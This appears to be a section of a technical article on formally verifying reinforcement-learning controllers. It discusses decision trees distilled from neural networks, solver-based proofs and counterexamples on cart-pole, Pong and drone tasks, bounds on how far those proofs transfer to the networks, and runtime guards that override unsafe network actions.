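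Tools that verify networks directly have improved since 2018, but they haven't made extraction unnecessary. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe mature tools for checking a single decision, such as whether a robot's network could choose "forward" with an obstacle just ahead and some noise in its sensors. Checking whole episodes is much harder because the tool has to follow every path the network and its surroundings could take together. The survey identifies scale as the main obstacle and notes that researchers still lack standard benchmarks for such checks.

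### From leaves to constraints

Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box of states and chooses one action throughout that box. Inside the box, the next state therefore depends only on the physics. If the physics is linear, a cart-pole tree with a single test gives these rules for every step t:

```
if angular_velocity(t) > 0:  state(t+1) = A * state(t) + B * (push right)
else:                        state(t+1) = A * state(t) + B * (push left)
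```

A and B are fixed tables of numbers that describe how the cart and pole move. Checking ten steps means writing these rules ten times and adding two conditions, that the first state lies in the allowed starting range and that the pole falls at some step. A constraint solver such as Z3 then searches for numbers that satisfy all of this. If it finds some, they describe a complete episode in which the tree fails. If it proves that none exist, the tree is safe for ten steps from every allowed start.

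One can write similar rules for a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, but each unit adds an if-then choice at every step. Over ten steps, a network with 64 units has 640 choices, while the one-test tree has ten.

Another method, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), follows boxes of states through time. It starts with the box of all starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds. It then moves each piece forward one step using its leaf's action, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. If no box touches an unsafe state within n steps, this proves that the tree is safe for n steps. An "unsafe" result may be a false alarm, because the enclosing boxes can include states that the tree never reaches.

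A tree with one test can double the number of boxes at every step, which gives about 1,000 boxes after 10 steps and more than 10⁶⁰ after 200. König and colleagues discard boxes that lie inside others with the same action, but memory still limits how far they can follow a cart-pole tree.

### A perfect score and a counterexample

Bastani and colleagues verified a decision tree that plays a simplified Pong game, in which the ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and the paddle is at the bottom. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel down and back up. Checking that the ball returns to the upper half within 40 steps from every allowed start there is enough to show that the tree never loses, because the same argument then applies to the next 40 steps, and so on.

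The extracted tree had 31 nodes and earned the maximum reward in test games, but Z3 still found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this problem, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network had other counterexamples.

Either of two changes repaired the system. The first added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in the states that led to the miss. The second kept the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

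Neither repair makes the proof apply to the network. The extra node changed the tree without regard to what the network does in those states, and the longer paddle changed the game. The network, like the tree, may well never lose, but the evidence for that still comes from its own test games.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues had no similar argument for extending a short check to a whole episode. They proved that their three-node tree keeps the pole up from any of the standard starts for the first ten steps, which is 5% of a 200-step episode. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds. The proof replaces the true physics with a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but it does not bound the approximation's error.

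König and colleagues found that extracted trees can fail after step ten. They used VIPER to extract 21 cart-pole trees, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128, from Q-learning networks and tried to verify each tree for 200 steps. They could not prove any of the trees safe, and for 20 of them they found real episodes that failed before step 200, so those results were not false alarms.

The three trees with the highest returns all averaged at least 490 out of 500 and passed the ten-step check, but two of them failed from some starts. For one of these, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. The third tree had neither a proof nor a known failure.

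These trees and their teachers differ from those in the 2018 work, and the trees also had to keep the cart on the track, which the 2018 proof did not require. Their failures therefore don't show that the original three-node tree fails, but they do show that a high return and a ten-step proof together are weak evidence about behavior over 200 steps. König and colleagues don't report whether the networks fail from the same starting states, so either the networks or the extraction could be responsible.

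The verifier can also help improve a tree. König and colleagues took trees trained directly on reward with SYMPOL, traced each predicted failure back ten steps, and started half of the new training episodes there. This raised the average number of provably safe cart-pole steps from 64 to at least 93, but reduced the average return from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a mountain-car task with only two state variables, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every allowed start. A distilled tree could be retrained the same way, but it would then learn from reward instead of from its network, so its behavior might diverge from the network's.

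### Stability and robustness

A controller is stable if the cart and pole settle at their target from every starting state in some region around it. This is harder than keeping the pole up. Bastani and colleagues found that neither their tree nor the network it was extracted from was stable, although the tree had earned a perfect return. Both could keep the pole from falling without ever settling.

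To get a stable tree, they switched the teacher to an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a planner that computes its actions from a model of the physics and is itself stable close to the target. The new tree had three nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed push. Near the target, the tree uses only one leaf's formula. An optimizer then searched for an energy-like function whose existence would prove the tree stable. This function must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing while the tree is in control.

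The search took 3.9 seconds and proved, for a polynomial approximation of the physics, that the tree is stable whenever all four variables start within 0.03 of the target. The standard starting range is 0.05 in each direction, so the proof covers only about 13% of the standard starts (0.6⁴), though the full stable region may be larger. The result also shows that a student can have a proven property that an earlier network for the same task lacks.

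The third property, robustness, concerns single decisions and measures how far the inputs can move from a given state before the policy changes its action. For a tree, a program can compute the exact distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. Bastani and colleagues computed it for their 769-node Pong tree in five random states and found distances from 0.5 to 2.8. Each state took just under three seconds, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the much larger DAgger tree with the same perfect score.

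They compared these times with those of Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, which took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. However, Reluplex checked a separate policy-gradient network that took seven numbers as input, not the tree's teacher, which worked from images. The comparison is reasonable evidence that trees are faster to check, but it doesn't show whether the tree and its teacher tolerate the same disturbances.

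### Drones that send messages

Farooq and Iqbal make a stronger claim about networks in their drone study, published in June 2026. Teams of drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to catch three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted one tree per drone. For their main results they used depth-15 trees, which agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time, evidently on states from the networks' own runs. With depth-20 trees, the process took 71% longer and verified the same number of properties.

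They then translated the trees for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a model with finitely many states. This model differs from the trees in two ways:

- Each leaf sometimes takes a random action instead of its own. On average, a leaf takes its own action with probability 0.94.
- To compute the chance that two drones collide, the model replaces the other drones with statistics from another 1,000 runs. Adding up the results for all ten pairs gives an upper limit for a team of five, provided that the figure for each pair is right.

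The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. To test whether the results carry over, Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes:

| Event | Model of the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team catches all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
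| Team makes a coordinated catch | 82.4% | 86.1% |

They conclude that the safety properties carry over to the networks to within 0.6 percentage points. They also say these differences lie within 95% confidence intervals, but each of the three safety differences is larger than the margin listed beside it. The differences are therefore probably real, although they are small and the networks are safer in all three comparisons.

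The match between the columns is good evidence that the model is realistic. But the evidence for the networks' 0.2% collision rate is the simulation, which would give the same figure without a fitted tree. Farooq and Iqbal are more cautious in their discussion, saying that they verify a probabilistic abstraction and do not claim guaranteed upper limits for the networks.

Only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range. This may explain why the collision figures match more closely than those for catching targets.

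### How far a proof carries over

The argument behind the cloning bound, T²ε, also limits how different the network's results can be. If the tree and the network are both deterministic and face the same start and the same chance events, such as gusts of wind, their episodes are identical until the first disagreement. If there is no disagreement within T steps, the network violates a safety property only if the tree does. Hence

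P(network violates) ≤ P(tree violates) + P(any disagreement within T steps).

As before, the chance of any disagreement is at most Tε, where ε is now the disagreement rate per step on the tree's states. This gives

P(network violates) ≤ P(tree violates) + Tε.

Farooq and Iqbal state the second inequality as a proposition and call it vacuous for their own figures. With ε = 0.021 and T = 200, it adds 4.2 to a probability that cannot exceed 1. For a team of drones, ε would have to count every step in which any drone's tree disagrees with its network, which makes the bound even weaker.

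At 200 steps, the agreement rate has to be extremely high before the limit becomes useful:

| Agreement per step | Added to the tree's violation probability |
|---|---|
| 97.9% | 4.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 0.02 |
| 99.9995% | 0.001 |

Even if a tree provably never fails and agrees with its network in 99.9% of the states the tree visits, the network could still fail in up to 20% of episodes.

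It is usually better to count episodes with at least one disagreement than to count every step where the tree and the network disagree, because several disagreements in one episode then count only once. The share of such episodes is also the same whether the tree or the network is in control, since both policies reach the state where they first disagree. The rates per step can differ because the policies can visit different states after that.

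DAgger's data collection also measures this share. If 3,000 independent episodes contain no disagreement, the chance of a disagreement in a new episode is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the tree provably never fails, the network's failure rate is also below about 0.001, with the same confidence.

A small tree will rarely pass this test. At 97.9% agreement, a 200-step episode contains about four disagreements on average. If the disagreements were independent, only about 1.4% of episodes would contain none.

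A more basic problem is that no tree is needed to bound the network's failure rate. If the network itself ran for 3,000 episodes without failing, that rate would be below about 0.001 with the same confidence. With a tree, though, the same number of episodes covers every property that anyone proves about the tree over those T steps, including properties that nobody had in mind during the test.

Neither test covers every start, which is the main advantage of a proof. A network that fails from 12 in 100 million starts is still well within a limit of 0.001. The limit also applies only to starts drawn the same way as in the test, so it could be wrong for a drone team that always starts in a tight cluster.

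### Trees that copy the network exactly

If the tree and the network always give the same output, the extra term disappears and the proof also holds for the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin et al., 2023) builds such trees from the network's weights instead of from examples of its behaviour.

The algorithm turns each ReLU unit's if-then choice into a test in the tree. Once the tests along a branch have determined whether each unit is active, the network is linear on that branch. Further tests then compare the network's scores for the possible actions until only one action can have the highest score. The algorithm removes branches that no state can reach.

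The resulting tree chooses the network's action in every state. Software can verify the tree while the network stays in control. Compared with verifying the network directly, this was up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and twice as fast on cart-pole in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

The tests are oblique, so the leaves are no longer simple boxes. The number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the network's largest hidden layer, much slower than the exponential growth of earlier exact methods. Large networks still produce large trees, which are unlikely to help anyone understand the policy. The two benchmarks are small, and the speed-up on cart-pole was modest.

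### Programs that override the network

The network can be safe without always agreeing with a verified program, as long as each action it takes leads to a state from which the program is known to be safe. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, check this condition while the network is running.

They first extract a program. For an inverted pendulum with an adjustable force, one of their programs is

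force = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.

The search queries the network on-policy by running each candidate program and comparing its actions with the network's in the states the program reaches. Its objective also includes a large penalty for unsafe states.

They then look for a polynomial E that satisfies three conditions:

- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E is positive in every unsafe state.
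- E never increases while the program is in control.

The program then never leaves the region where E ≤ 0, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If the search finds no such polynomial that works for all the starting states, it tries a smaller set of them, then looks for another program to cover the rest. The final program switches between these pieces, of which the cart-pole program had four.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the proof does not automatically apply to the network, which may do things that the program does not. They therefore use the program as a guard:

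```
next = predicted state after the network's action
if E(next) <= 0:  take the network's action
else:             take the program's action
```

If the current state is in the safe region, the next one will be too, whichever action the guard takes. This proves that the network and guard together stay safe for an unlimited number of steps, without analyzing the network's weights.

They tested the method on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the program never had to intervene. The results for four of the others were:

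| Task | Failed runs, network alone | Interventions by the guard | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The guard prevented all of these failures. On cart-pole, it intervened in about 0.04% of steps, so the network chose nearly every action and the system settled almost three times as fast as with the program alone. On the oscillator, it intervened in about 2% of steps and made the controller 21% slower to run. Zhu and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

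A low agreement rate does not make the guarded system unsafe, but it can make the guard intervene more often. The guard also intervenes more than necessary if E describes too small a region. More complicated polynomials can describe larger regions, but they take longer to find and evaluate. For the eight-car platoon, the search found polynomials of degree 2 and 4 but timed out at degree 8.

An error in the model of the physics can undermine the guarantee, because the guard uses the model to predict the next state and the proof about the program relies on it too. Zhu and colleagues can allow for disturbances of limited size, such as an uncertain curve in the road. When the physics changes in a known way, they build a new guard, which takes much less time than training a new network. For a cart-pole with a longer pole, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs, and a new guard prevented all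 three failures with eight interventions.

Interventions can also help to train the network. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes REVEL, a method that treats them as feedback and uses imitation learning to improve the network. This partly reverses the roles in distillation, because the network learns from the program that guards it.

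### Deploying, guarding and explaining

When a verified tree replaces the network, the proof applies to the policy in control, even if the tree and the network disagree. The replacement can still perform much worse than the network, as the programs' settling times show. A guard avoids much of this loss in performance, but it requires a model of the physics and enough computing power to run both policies at every step.

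When a tree serves only to explain the network, the network remains in control without a guard, so a proof about the tree is relevant to the network only if the two agree almost perfectly. In simplified Pong, the first tree would have led a reader to expect the network to miss balls near the edge, but the network did not do so from the starting state in question. The repaired tree might lead the same reader to believe that someone had proved the network unbeatable.

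Counterexamples transfer to the network more easily than proofs do. A solver's counterexample includes an exact starting state, so anyone with a simulator can run the network from that state and see whether it fails too. If the simulator is deterministic, one episode is enough to check that start. This could find network failures that random testing would almost never reach, such as the ones that occur from 12 in 100 million starts. If the network succeeds, the two policies disagree in at least one state of the episode, and the network's action there is a useful label for training the next tree.
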